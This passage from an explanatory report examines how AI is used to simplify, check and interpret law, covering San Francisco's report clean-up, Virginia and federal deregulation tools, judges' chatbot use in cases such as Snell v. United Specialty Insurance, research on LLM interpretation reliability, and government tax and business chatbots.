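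The systems still sometimes confused related legal concepts or misread exceptions. These errors matter more when lawmakers use the systems to decide which laws to repeal than when lawyers use them for search. A lawyer can quickly discard an irrelevant search result, but repealing a provision because a system misread its exception changes people's rights.

### San Francisco's 362-page clean-up

San Francisco's municipal code and resolutions run to about 16 million words. *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes how RegLab and the City Attorney's Office used STARA to list every report that city law requires. They found 528. The number had more than doubled since 2000, while the city's workforce had grown by about 10%. One provision required a report every two years on newspaper racks, which the city no longer has.

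The city's lawyers then asked departments which reports still served a purpose. In 2025 they proposed deleting or merging 36% of the requirements that the city could amend. City Attorney David Chiu said the code was so long that his office would probably never have attempted this without the tool.

The ordinance took about another year to pass. By June 2026 it was 362 pages long, and Mission Local (2026) reports that the clerk of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, had trouble working out what parts of it changed. The official summary did not mention every change. Although the ordinance was meant to simplify the law, Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Claude, Anthropic's LLM, to understand it.

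The board postponed the vote for two weeks and restored some of the reports, including those on domestic violence and sexual harassment. It then passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 4. According to Mission Local (2026), one opponent objected that audits of the city's surveillance technology would now happen every five years instead of annually. San Francisco Public Press puts the final number of reports eliminated at about 140, roughly a third of those the code regularly required.

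This is a success for the counter-argument, since the tool found clutter that people had missed for decades and the city removed a good deal of it. But while few people would defend a report on newspaper racks, an annual audit of police cameras has plenty of likely defenders. Choosing which requirements to keep took a vote, and better search didn't make that vote easier. The ordinance also mostly reduced paperwork for city departments, so a resident who wants to rent out the flat above her garage has about as much law to read as before.

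### Virginia and Ohio

Virginia reports much larger cuts, but AI had little to do with most of them. In 2022 Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered agencies to cut the requirements in their regulations by 25%, and created an office to oversee the work. The Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026) says agencies cut their requirements by 35.7%, from 335,511 to 215,727.

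Route Fifty's *Inside Virginia’s AI-driven streamlining of regulations* (2025) puts the reduction at 26.8% before the AI review began in July 2025. An adviser to Vulcan Technologies, which supplied the AI, told Reason that the state had gone through its regulations "line by line" before that review. At most 8.9 percentage points of the reduction therefore came after the review began, and agencies would presumably have made some of those cuts without AI.

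The count also includes changes that removed no text. Virginia cut the required training for cosmetologists from 1,500 hours to 1,000, and the office gave the licensing board credit for a third of the associated requirements. The change may be sensible, but it doesn't make the rule easier to understand.

The building code shows how much this matters. The housing department judged 98.5% of its 161,262 requirements critical to health, safety and welfare, so it could not delete a quarter of them. Instead it claimed credit for savings it calculated at $24,102 per new house, or 25.7% of the estimated cost of regulation per house. The same percentage of the department's requirements is about 41,400, which is more than a third of the reduction for the whole state.

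Virginia also cut its guidance documents, which explain regulations to the public, from 24.2 million words to 12.2 million, almost entirely by withdrawing whole documents that were outdated or unnecessary. The AI tool suggested that most guidance documents could be 10% to 50% shorter, but agencies had only begun the harder work of making those edits when Youngkin's term ended.

His successor, Abigail Spanberger, issued a new order on regulatory review in 2026. According to a critical opinion piece in Cardinal News (2026), the order abolished the oversight office and ended the annual plans in which agencies listed upcoming changes. An election can undo the offices and procedures for simplifying law, even if the software works well.

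Ohio has used AI to look for redundant and outdated text in its administrative code. Jon Husted, then the lieutenant governor, credited the effort with removing about 2.2 million words, though a word count doesn't measure how many legal duties were removed. Husted is now a US senator, and FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026) lists him among the sponsors of a bill for an annual AI review of federal regulations. Agencies would still decide what to do about the rules the review identified.

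### The federal deregulation tool

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had a far more ambitious goal of eliminating half of all federal regulations by January 2026. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, relaying a July 2025 *Washington Post* investigation, describes a "Deregulation Decision Tool" that would analyse about 200,000 regulations. A presentation predicted that around 100,000 of them would be fit to delete.

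The tool had already made "decisions" on 1,083 sections of regulation at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks, though these were only recommendations and did not themselves repeal any rules. One HUD employee said it had made several errors. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes documents about SweetREX, a tool that sorted rules into "keep, delete, or partial delete" and is apparently the same project. A person familiar with the documents could not tell from them whether HUD had rescinded any rule based on the tool's recommendations.

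By McLaughlin's count, the whole Code of Federal Regulations lost only 0.87% of its restrictions in the administration's first year. Finding a rule to cut is a small part of repealing it. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and justify its decision, and a court can strike down a repeal that skips these steps.

DOGE told HUD's staff that lawyers and officials would stay in control, but its instructions made elimination "the default case". Anyone who disagreed had to record their reasons in a spreadsheet. An official with four hundred rows to check in a week will probably let most of the deletions stand, so the AI's interpretation of the law could prevail without anyone having properly agreed with it.

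The tool also used criteria other than complexity. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that it looked for rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited innovation or used race-based classifications. A ban on dumping solvent in rivers, for example, is expensive for a factory but easy to understand, so deleting it would reduce the burden of regulation without making the law noticeably simpler.

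### Checking bills before they pass

AI could also stop mistakes from entering the law. In December 2025 Estonia's parliament amended the country's gambling tax and accidentally exempted online casinos. Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax* explains that the 5.5% rate for 2026 applied only to "skill games" because the drafters had left out games of chance.

A member of the public used a home-made AI tool for checking legislation to find the error. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts the cost at about €2 million a month. Parliament approved a correction in February. The finance minister blamed the legislators, and SBC News (2026) reports that parliament's administration dismissed an official but said the error was not the only reason. Prime Minister Kristen Michal has since encouraged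 parliament to consider using AI to check bills.

This seems a good use of the technology. Everyone knew what the tax was supposed to do, so a checker could compare the text with that purpose, and a person could confirm the omission by reading one clause. A checker is less useful where legislators disagree about the purpose or have left a phrase vague to get a majority. A reliable checker might even encourage longer bills, since drafters could attempt more intricate provisions with less fear of embarrassing mistakes.

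### Is the writing the problem?

Law can also be simplified without deleting provisions, by writing the same rules better. Psychologists have found good evidence that this would help.

In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (2022), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson compared contracts with nine other kinds of English. Contracts had far more rare words, passive verbs and centre-embedded clauses, which are clauses that interrupt another clause. Here is an invented example:

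> The tenant, if the landlord, after receiving the notice that section 4 requires, has not objected within ten days, may keep a dog.

The reader has to hold "the tenant" in mind for twenty words before finding out what the tenant may do. A clearer version could say the same thing without changing tenancy law: "The tenant must first give the landlord the notice that section 4 requires. If the landlord does not object within ten days of receiving it, the tenant may keep a dog."

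The researchers then gave people contract excerpts with the same content in both styles. Readers understood and remembered the plainer versions better, and centre-embedding hurt their recall more than the other features did. In a follow-up, *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), lawyers also did better with plain versions and considered them just as enforceable. That counts against the idea that lawyers need the difficult style to be precise.

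A third study, *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (2024), helps explain why the style persists. Ordinary Americans used more centre-embedded sentences when asked to write a law against a crime such as burglary or drunk driving than when asked to tell a story about the same crime or explain the law to a foreign visitor. They seemed to think that laws should be written in legalese. LLMs learn from existing statutes, so they may well use the same style when drafting laws unless told not to.

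These experiments hold the legal content constant, so they show that bad writing makes law harder to read, but not that the content itself is easy. Plain sentences would not shorten a chain of thirty-two cross-references, reconcile a city code with a state statute, or settle what "reasonable care" means. A taxpayer subject to four overlapping phase-outs would still have to calculate all four.

### Can an LLM rewrite law without changing it?

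LLMs make it easy to rewrite legal text in plain language, and the results can help readers. Ash, Kesari and colleagues tested AI-written summaries of court opinions in *Translating Legalese* (2023). People understood the key features of a ruling better with these summaries than with existing expert ones, and those with less formal education benefited especially.

However, a reader can understand a summary and still be wrong about the law. An LLM might summarise the dog clause as "You can keep a dog unless your landlord objects". This is easy to follow, but a tenant who relied on it might never send the notice, and a landlord might think an objection after three weeks was still valid. Afane and colleagues found legal search tools misreading exceptions, which is a concern for summaries too, because exceptions are what a short paraphrase is most likely to drop.

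A stricter test would be to give one group of lawyers the original and another the paraphrase, then ask both to decide the same fifty cases. If the two groups disagreed more than two groups who had both read the original, the paraphrase would have changed the rule. Newer models will probably do better on this test than the ones in these studies, but a legislature should still run it before replacing its statutes with plainer ones.

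### Simple explanations of complicated law

Governments usually leave the statute alone and publish a simpler explanation of it. *Simplexity: Plain Language and the Tax Law* (2017), by Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, studies the guides that the US tax agency writes for taxpayers. Blank and Osofsky use "simplexity" to mean clear, simple explanations that don't reveal the law's complexity or reduce it by changing the law. The guides sometimes present a disputed question as settled, add the agency's own interpretation or omit an exception.

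Blank and Osofsky recognise the benefits of simplified explanations of the law, since most people could not file a tax return from the statute itself. But a taxpayer with a good adviser can find and claim an exception that a guide leaves out, while someone who relies on the guide may pay too much. Official chatbots can now give simplified explanations to anyone who asks.

Simplexity could also weaken the pressure for reform. Suppose a housing benefit depends on a circular definition of income, and a government website tells claimants only that "your benefit falls as you earn more". Claimants who never run into the definition won't press anyone to fix it. In Benzarti and Wallossek's tax survey, however, people who used software still wanted a simpler system, which suggests this effect has limits.

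An agency could record every exception and disputed point that its plain summaries leave out, and send the list to the legislature. An LLM could compile a first draft cheaply. Legislators would then know which parts of the law were too complicated to explain to the people bound by them, though they would still need a majority to change them.

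## How far do judges rely on AI to interpret law, and how well does it do?

Judges' use of AI matters more to the law than anyone else's. A tenant who accepts a chatbot's mistaken reading of a lease harms one household, but a court's reading binds the parties, and an appeal court's can bind every court below it. American judges now use AI, but mostly for tasks other than deciding what a law means.

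### What judges use AI for

The best figures come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which reports a December 2025 survey sent to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily.

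The survey also asked what they used AI for, and 110 judges answered:

| Task | Share of judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

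Only two judges said they used AI to make decisions, but the survey had no option for interpreting a legal text. A judge who asked a chatbot what a phrase meant might have ticked "legal research", "informing decisions" or nothing, so the survey can't show how many judges use AI to interpret legal texts.

The random sample is an advantage, and Linna believes this is the first such study of federal judges to use one, according to Northwestern University's *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026). But most of the sample didn't reply, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI or worried about it. If none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had ever used AI, the true share in the sample would be about 14%. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on them. Only six appeal judges replied, though appeal judges do the most to settle what statutes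 mean.

Judges may also not know whether others in their chambers use AI. About 40% said that others, such as law clerks, used it for legal research, and several said they weren't sure.

Some courts have gone further and bought AI designed for judges. In March 2026 the Los Angeles County court announced a trial of Learned Hand, a tool made by a start-up. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* reports that half a dozen civil judges are using it, at a cost of a little over $300,000 into early 2027. The tool summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, using samples of the judge's writing. The company says courts in ten states use it, and the Michigan Supreme Court uses it to review applications for permission to appeal.

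Whether a judge has delegated any interpretation depends on what the judge asks AI to do and when. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told the *Washington Post* that he has AI turn court filings into a timeline (Wu, *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*). In areas of law he knows well, he also sometimes has it draft a ruling after he has decided the case, which saves work but leaves the interpretation to him.

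Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit, described a use of AI that is closer to interpretation. His court uses a tool to analyse the law behind the parties' filings and check whether a point is good law. The tool links to its sources, so a judge can read them and form a view of the law before agreeing with the result. A judge who accepts the result without reading them has delegated the question to the tool.

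### Caseload or complexity?

Judges who explain why they use AI mostly cite saving time. Rodriguez says his clerks would otherwise spend up to an hour on each chronology. Patterson cites the rising number of court filings. Shlomo Klapper, who founded Learned Hand after working as a law clerk, recalls cases that sat on his desk for nearly a year because he never had five spare hours to read the motions. He expects the backlog to grow as chatbots help more people file cases without lawyers. The biggest benefit for judges who adopted AI early was quicker administrative work, such as writing speeches, according to a National Center for State Courts report covered in Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*.

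None of the judges says that statutes have become too complicated to read. Samantha Jessner, one of the Los Angeles judges, comes closest. She asks the tool which authorities control a subject and uses it to learn more about an unfamiliar area of law. There is therefore little evidence for the step in the feedback loop where complex law leads judges to use AI. Complexity could still contribute indirectly, since complex law probably makes motions longer.

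The survey can't separate the two explanations either. About 32% of the bankruptcy judges used AI at least weekly, compared with 14% of district judges, though only 31 bankruptcy judges replied. Bankruptcy judges work with a long, technical code, but they also handle many similar cases.

### Judge Newsom and the trampoline

The clearest example of a judge asking AI to interpret a text is *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), and caseload was not the reason. A landscaper had installed an in-ground trampoline in a client's yard, and the client sued him after a child got hurt on it. His insurance covered claims arising from "landscaping", so one question was whether installing a trampoline counted.

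Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, spent hours on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" and found dictionaries little help. He then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning and whether it covered the trampoline. The court resolved the case on another ground, but Newsom wrote a separate concurring opinion disclosing and defending the experiment. He wrote, "I just want people to know that I did this," according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

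He did it again later that year in *United States v. Deleon*. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence for a robber who has "physically restrained" someone, and the dispute was whether threatening a person with a gun counts as physical restraint. This time he asked three chatbots, ten times each, what the phrase ordinarily means.

Newsom's argument starts from the common principle in American law that courts should usually read words as an ordinary English speaker would. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested that the most useful way to settle such questions would be to poll a hundred ordinary speakers. Judges rarely do that. They use dictionaries and their own sense of the language, and both leave room to pick the answer that suits them. LLMs learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, so Newsom expects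 them to offer "useful statistical predictions about how, in the main, ordinary people ordinarily use words". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) summarises supporters' further arguments that a model could be more consistent than judges and make it harder to shop around among dictionaries. In *Deleon*, Newsom proposed only that LLMs could help alongside the traditional tools.

In a third well-known case, *Ross v. United States*, a judge used AI on a question of fact. The local appeal court in Washington, D.C. overturned an animal cruelty conviction in 2025 because it found too little evidence that a dog left in a hot car had suffered. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. He thought it was common knowledge that a dog shut in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat will suffer, and he checked this with ChatGPT. Judge John Howard wrote separately that judges will have to become competent with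 AI tools even if they would rather avoid them.

The case of the dog in the hot car shows a weakness in using AI to establish what everybody knows. A chatbot's answer may be good evidence that hot cars harm dogs, but it is poor evidence that everybody knows this, because a chatbot can also give facts that few people know, such as the melting point of tungsten.

### What a chatbot's answer is based on

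Newsom's argument depends on a model's answer reflecting the ordinary writing in its training data. Daniel Ho, who directs Stanford's RegLab, told The Verge that it is a mistake to treat a chatbot as "a lookup engine for American English" (*All rise for JudgeGPT*, 2026). Developers first train a model to predict text and then train it further to give the kind of answer they want. They seldom publish what went into either stage, so a judge can't tell how much of an answer comes from ordinary usage and how much from the later training.

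A chatbot's answer may also draw on the wrong kind of text. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a chatbot asked to define a word probably relies on writing about the word, such as dictionary entries and forum arguments, rather than on everyday uses of it. If so, a judge who consults a chatbot instead of a dictionary may still be getting dictionary definitions, reworded.

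Neither point proves the answers wrong, because a model could reach the ordinary meaning in an unexpected way. Comparing its answers with people's would show whether it does.

### When the wording of the question changes the answer

Purushothama and colleagues made that comparison with 138 invented insurance disputes. More than 1,300 Americans had already judged whether the policy covered the loss, about thirty per dispute. The researchers gave the same disputes to fifteen models: GPT-4, GPT-2, and versions of Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma. They worded each question in nine ways, for example by asking "yes or no?" or "no or yes?", or by asking whether the model disagreed that the policy covered the loss.

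Across 2,070 pairings of a model with a dispute, the model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only 9. Three models gave the same answer to every dispute when asked the plain yes-or-no question, so they were almost certainly not responding to the facts.

The headline result is a little unfair to GPT-4, the strongest model. One of the nine wordings asks whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, a double negative that would confuse many people. GPT-4 gave the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. The people in the study saw only one wording, so we can't tell how much their answers would also have shifted with the wording.

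GPT-4 matched people's views moderately well. With the wording that worked best, its answers accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought each loss was covered. They predicted the majority view 83% of the time, after the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off between yes and no. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time.

Some of the misses were large. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of "water from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, while GPT-4's output strongly favoured coverage.

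Jonathan Choi, a law professor, took five contract disputes from earlier work by two supporters of AI interpretation, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, and generated 2,000 paraphrases of the question for each. The LLMs' answers depended heavily on the phrasing, and also on the model and the method of extracting a verdict from its output. In the paper's title, Choi calls off-the-shelf LLMs "unreliable judges".

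Because a model's answer can change with the wording of the question, a lawyer on either side can try fifty versions in an afternoon and show the court only the most helpful answer. Lawyers can also pick among dictionaries, but they have a limited number to choose from. Newsom's ten repetitions in *Deleon* don't solve this problem, because repeating one question measures how much the answers vary by chance, not how much they would change with different wording.

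### A test with an answer key

These studies compare models with opinion polls. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that no experiment can show that a model reads law correctly, because nobody has access to the correct answers. Lawyers disagree about what makes an interpretation right, so a high score may show only that the model agrees with whoever wrote the test.

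In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) use a test with known answers. They took real contracts and hid a clause the parties had negotiated, usually one providing for some future event. They then gave ordinary people, experienced lawyers, and LLMs the rest of the contract and a situation in which the missing clause would matter, and asked them to predict what it provided. Ordinary people were right about half the time, roughly twice the rate of guessing. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and the LLMs 88%. The LLMs' answers were consistent across models and prompts, the opposite of what the insurance study found.

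The models did well partly because most contracts resemble other contracts. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. The models were nearly always right when the hidden clause was commercially normal, but their accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had agreed to something unusual. Even then, they did better than every group of people. When the researchers changed other terms of a contract, the predictions moved in the direction the new terms implied, so the models weren't just reproducing a standard form.

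This is the best evidence so far that an LLM can recover what the drafters of a legal text intended. It applies less well to statutes. Two companies making a contract usually want a deal that works, and a missing clause is often one they would have agreed on. Legislators sometimes leave a phrase vague because they couldn't agree, so there is no missing clause to recover. Arbel and Hoffman make the same exception for contracts whose parties deliberately left a disagreement open.

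Vague standards such as "reasonable care" pose a different problem because they call for a judgement about conduct. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2026) finds that models reproduce some surprising patterns in how ordinary people judge such cases. When people decide whether someone was negligent, they give more weight to what others usually do than to costs and benefits, and the models' answers show the same pattern. A judge could use the models to check whether their own sense of "reasonable" differs from the public's. Arbel warns that these results also depend on the wording of the prompt.

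### Models and judges on the same case

Two experiments compare models with sitting judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, and the same had been true of law students. The judges had done the opposite, letting the defendant's character influence them even though it was legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a human judge, but none worked.

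Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a case about a passenger hurt in a car accident, in which the court had to decide which state's law applied. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 and 61 federal judges decided versions of the case that differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might require the law of the place where the accident happened, while a standard might require the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute.

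GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time. The judges were less consistent and made some outright errors. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, according to a passage of the paper quoted on Hacker News, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

A perfect score means more for the rule than for the standard. A standard is meant to give the court discretion, so a judge who departs from the obvious answer may be using that discretion properly. Posner and Saran make this point in another passage from the same Hacker News discussion. Posner also questioned whether the strict approach is a virtue, asking "Would you want law students to be judges?" in an April 2026 lecture where he pointed out that law students decide cases this way.

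Whether it is better for the model to ignore sympathy depends on why judges respond to it. If one defendant gets a better result because he seems likeable, the model's indifference is fairer. But sometimes a sympathetic fact is a sign that the rule is producing a result its drafters never wanted, and a good judge should notice that.

Simulated cases also come with the legal research already done. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) lists questions a real court has to settle first: which country's law applies, which version was in force at the time, whether a special law displaces a general one, and who has to prove what. Several of these problems come from overlapping laws, a kind of complexity that software handles only in part. The paper, which is an analysis rather than an experiment, recommends starting with simple cases.

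### Newer models

The strongest model in the insurance study was GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so a judge in late 2026 can't use the study's results to determine how stable current models are. Running the same nine wordings on current models would be cheap and more useful than further argument about the old results.

Other tests do cover recent models. On Vals AI's *LegalBench leaderboard*, which scores models on a collection of legal reasoning tasks, Claude Fable 5 gets 88.56% and Gemini 4 Argon 88.30%. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, gets 87.03%. Scores have barely moved while models have improved greatly at other things. The remaining questions may be very hard, or some may have disputed answers, as legal questions do. The scores also don't show whether a model would change its answer if someone rephrased the question.

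In a blind comparison by Salinas and colleagues (2026), law professors preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to those of their colleagues in about 76% of match-ups on average. However, the professors were picking the better answer, and a well-organised answer can be wrong. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) tried newer models on questions from an appeal court hearing. The answers were strong, though the models had trouble with a fabricated court holding. Ho and Martin want the judiciary to have its own secure system for testing the latest models, because judges currently have no good way to try them.

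A current chatbot's answer also depends on what the judge asks for. In *Legal interpretation and AI*, Janeček and Sartor (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking whether the rule "No vehicles in the park" covers bicycles. It replied that the answer depends on the rule's purpose, and that bicycles are probably covered if the aim is to protect pedestrians but less likely to be covered if the aim is to keep out engine noise. Like a good clerk's memo, this reply leaves the choice to the judge. If the model had been asked for only a yes or no, it would have had to make that choice itself.

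### False citations and first drafts

In 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in a dispute over teaching policy in Mississippi and Julien Neals in a New Jersey securities case, issued orders containing errors that AI had produced. Between them, the orders contained citations to cases that don't exist, made-up quotations and a wrong description of a plaintiff's allegations. Wu reports that an intern and a clerk had used AI. Lawyers in the cases spotted the errors, and the judges withdrew and corrected the orders. Neals then banned generative AI from research and drafting in his chambers.

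Anyone who looks up the citation can catch an invented case, and the lawyer on the losing side has every reason to look. A real case that the AI has misread is harder to catch. Legal research tools invent fewer cases because they work from a database of real ones, but they can still misread those cases. A Stanford study in 2024 found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which publishes Westlaw, made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries, though both companies say their products have improved a lot since. Westlaw's AI research tools, which did poorly in the unemployment insurance test by Afane and colleagues, are the ones federal judges reported using most.

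An AI draft can also influence a judge even when it contains no errors. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles district attorney, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a clerk's tentative ruling sways a judge who hasn't taken a position, and that an AI draft could do the same. A local judge outside the pilot agreed that even a rejected draft becomes "your reference point". The court requires judges to review and edit every draft, but that doesn't remove the influence if they read the draft before deciding. Rodriguez avoids the problem by deciding before he asks for a draft.

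Hochman compares AI with clerks, but relying on AI could be worse in one way. Each clerk works for one judge or a few, and clerks disagree with each other. If hundreds of judges start from the same model's draft, they may all lean the same way on an unsettled point, and their agreement would look like independent support for that reading. A court could measure this influence by giving judges the AI draft before they form a view in a randomly chosen half of cases, and afterwards in the other half. If judges agreed with the draft much more often when they saw it first, that would suggest it was influencing their views.

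### Rules that don't reach the judge

The federal courts' rulemaking on AI has mostly concerned evidence from the parties. Proposed Rule 707 would require a party that offers a machine's output without an expert witness to show that the output meets the reliability standard for expert testimony. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment. Critics said the rule was broad enough that it could cover routine evidence such as location data, and that poorer litigants could not afford the experts it would require.

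In May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule and held back a separate proposal on deepfakes (Mondaq, *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*). *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reports that the committee wanted time to study a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and organise a symposium. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

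Even if the courts had adopted Rule 707, it would not have covered a judge's own questions to a chatbot. If the landscaper in *Snell* had offered ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" as evidence, the rule might have required him to prove that ChatGPT was a reliable guide, and the insurer could have attacked the wording of his question. A judge who typed the same question in chambers would not have had to prove anything, and the two sides might never have known. In Los Angeles, judges must consider disclosing their use of generative AI but don't have to do so. About a quarter of the federal judges in the survey had no official policy on AI in their chambers.

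Newsom disclosed his questions, so others could criticise them. Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat a model's prediction as ordinary evidence that either side can contest, and that they let companies name the model in advance in a "Choice of Model" clause. For statutes, a judge could publish the exact question and the model's answer before ruling, and give both sides a week to respond.

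## How do agencies and the public use machines to learn what the law requires?

Most people learn what the law means from a government website, a helpline or, lately, a chatbot rather than from a judge, and they usually accept what they find there. American agencies began automating their explanations of the law well before LLMs existed, and the newer tools share the problems of the older ones.

### The tax agency's online assistant

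The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, first built its Interactive Tax Assistant for its own telephone staff, who had been looking up callers' questions in printed guides and giving inconsistent answers. From 2008 the software showed them which questions to ask and what answer to read out. In 2010 the IRS put a version on its website. *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky, 2023) reports that the online version gets more than 2.5 million visits in a typical year and had over 5 million in 2020.

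The assistant is a decision tree, and agency staff approve all of its questions and answers in advance:

1. The taxpayer picks a topic, such as "Do I Need to File a Tax Return?" There were 55 topics in January 2021.
2. The assistant asks a series of questions with fixed choices, and each reply determines the next question.
3. A screen headed "Answers" gives the result, addressed to "you".

This works well for simple questions. Someone who asked in April 2020 when their tax return was due would have learned, after a few clicks, that the deadline had moved to 15 July because of the pandemic. Cauble (2026) describes a similar IRS tool, the EITC Assistant, which tells workers whether they qualify for the earned income tax credit and roughly how much they would get.

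The assistant does worse when the law is unsettled or has exceptions. Blank and Osofsky imagine a car salesman who wants to take an MBA and move into management. The assistant asks whether he needs the degree to meet the minimum educational requirements of his trade. He says no and answers a few more questions, and the assistant tells him he can deduct the cost. It doesn't mention that the IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others.

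In their second example, the assistant's answer goes against the taxpayer. A university offers a student a swimming scholarship, and her parents ask if it is taxable. The assistant asks how much of the money is "payment for services" she has to perform. She has to swim in meets and attend fundraisers, so they answer "All", and the assistant tells them the scholarship is taxable. It never asks whether the university would cancel the scholarship if she couldn't compete, for example because of injury. Under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is tax-free if the university doesn't cancel it in that situation. The offer letter says she has to stay fit enough to swim, so the family might or might not win that argument.

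In both cases the taxpayers did the difficult legal interpretation themselves, probably without noticing. Two parents had to decide, in a multiple-choice question, whether swimming in a meet counts as a "service," which is a question for a tax lawyer. The assistant then presented the result as the IRS's answer.

Tools that accept typed questions can also leave out a rule that matters to the person asking. Emma, the US immigration agency's virtual assistant, sorts each question into a topic and shows the standard text for it. When Blank and Osofsky asked whether a permanent resident could leave the country for eight months, Emma replied that trips of less than a year usually don't affect permanent resident status. But an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence that people need to become citizens. That warning was on a different page, behind a link that didn't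 look important. A lawyer would probably have asked whether the traveller hoped to become a citizen.

### Why taxpayers can't rely on the answer

If the salesman deducts his tuition and the IRS disagrees, the assistant's answer won't help him. American courts have held that informal guidance can't change what the tax statutes and regulations mean. Taxpayers can rely on positions the IRS announces in its weekly bulletin, which doesn't include the assistant's answers. He may also have to pay a penalty. One defence is that he had a "reasonable basis" for the deduction, but that basis must come from a fixed list of authorities that doesn't include the assistant. Cauble (2025), in *Exceptional Cases*, notes that people misled by such guidance have little legal remedy.

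He might also struggle to prove what the assistant told him, because no federal agency in the study published an archive of changes to its tool. If the swimmer's parents pay tax they didn't owe, they may never find out, because the IRS has no reason to challenge their return.

Officials told Blank and Osofsky that people don't read long answers, and user tests and complaints supported this. But the agencies mostly evaluated whether the tools were easy to use and paid little attention to how well the answers matched the law. Officials also thought users shouldn't rely on the answers, although most users have no lawyer to give them better ones.

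Blank and Osofsky recommend letting people use an answer as a defence against penalties, publishing the whole decision tree and giving users a record of the exchange. These requests seem modest. Under the first, the salesman would still owe the tax if he was wrong, but the IRS couldn't also penalise him for following its website.

### New York's chatbot

New York City released a chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check the city's rules, as part of its MyCity digital project. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's cloud AI services and generated its answers. Reporters who tested it in 2024 got incorrect answers, including that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers. Another answer was that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

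The chatbot made these mistakes because it failed to find the right text or stick to it, tasks that software is supposed to be good at. Legal complexity doesn't explain them, since the rule that shops must take cash is short and clear, and a business owner who found it would have understood it.

New York City's official in charge of small business services had earlier mentioned an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a passenger and led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). After the test results came out, the city kept its own chatbot running. It fixed some answers, narrowed the range of questions and told users not to treat the responses as legal advice, even though the chatbot was meant to tell businesses what the law required.

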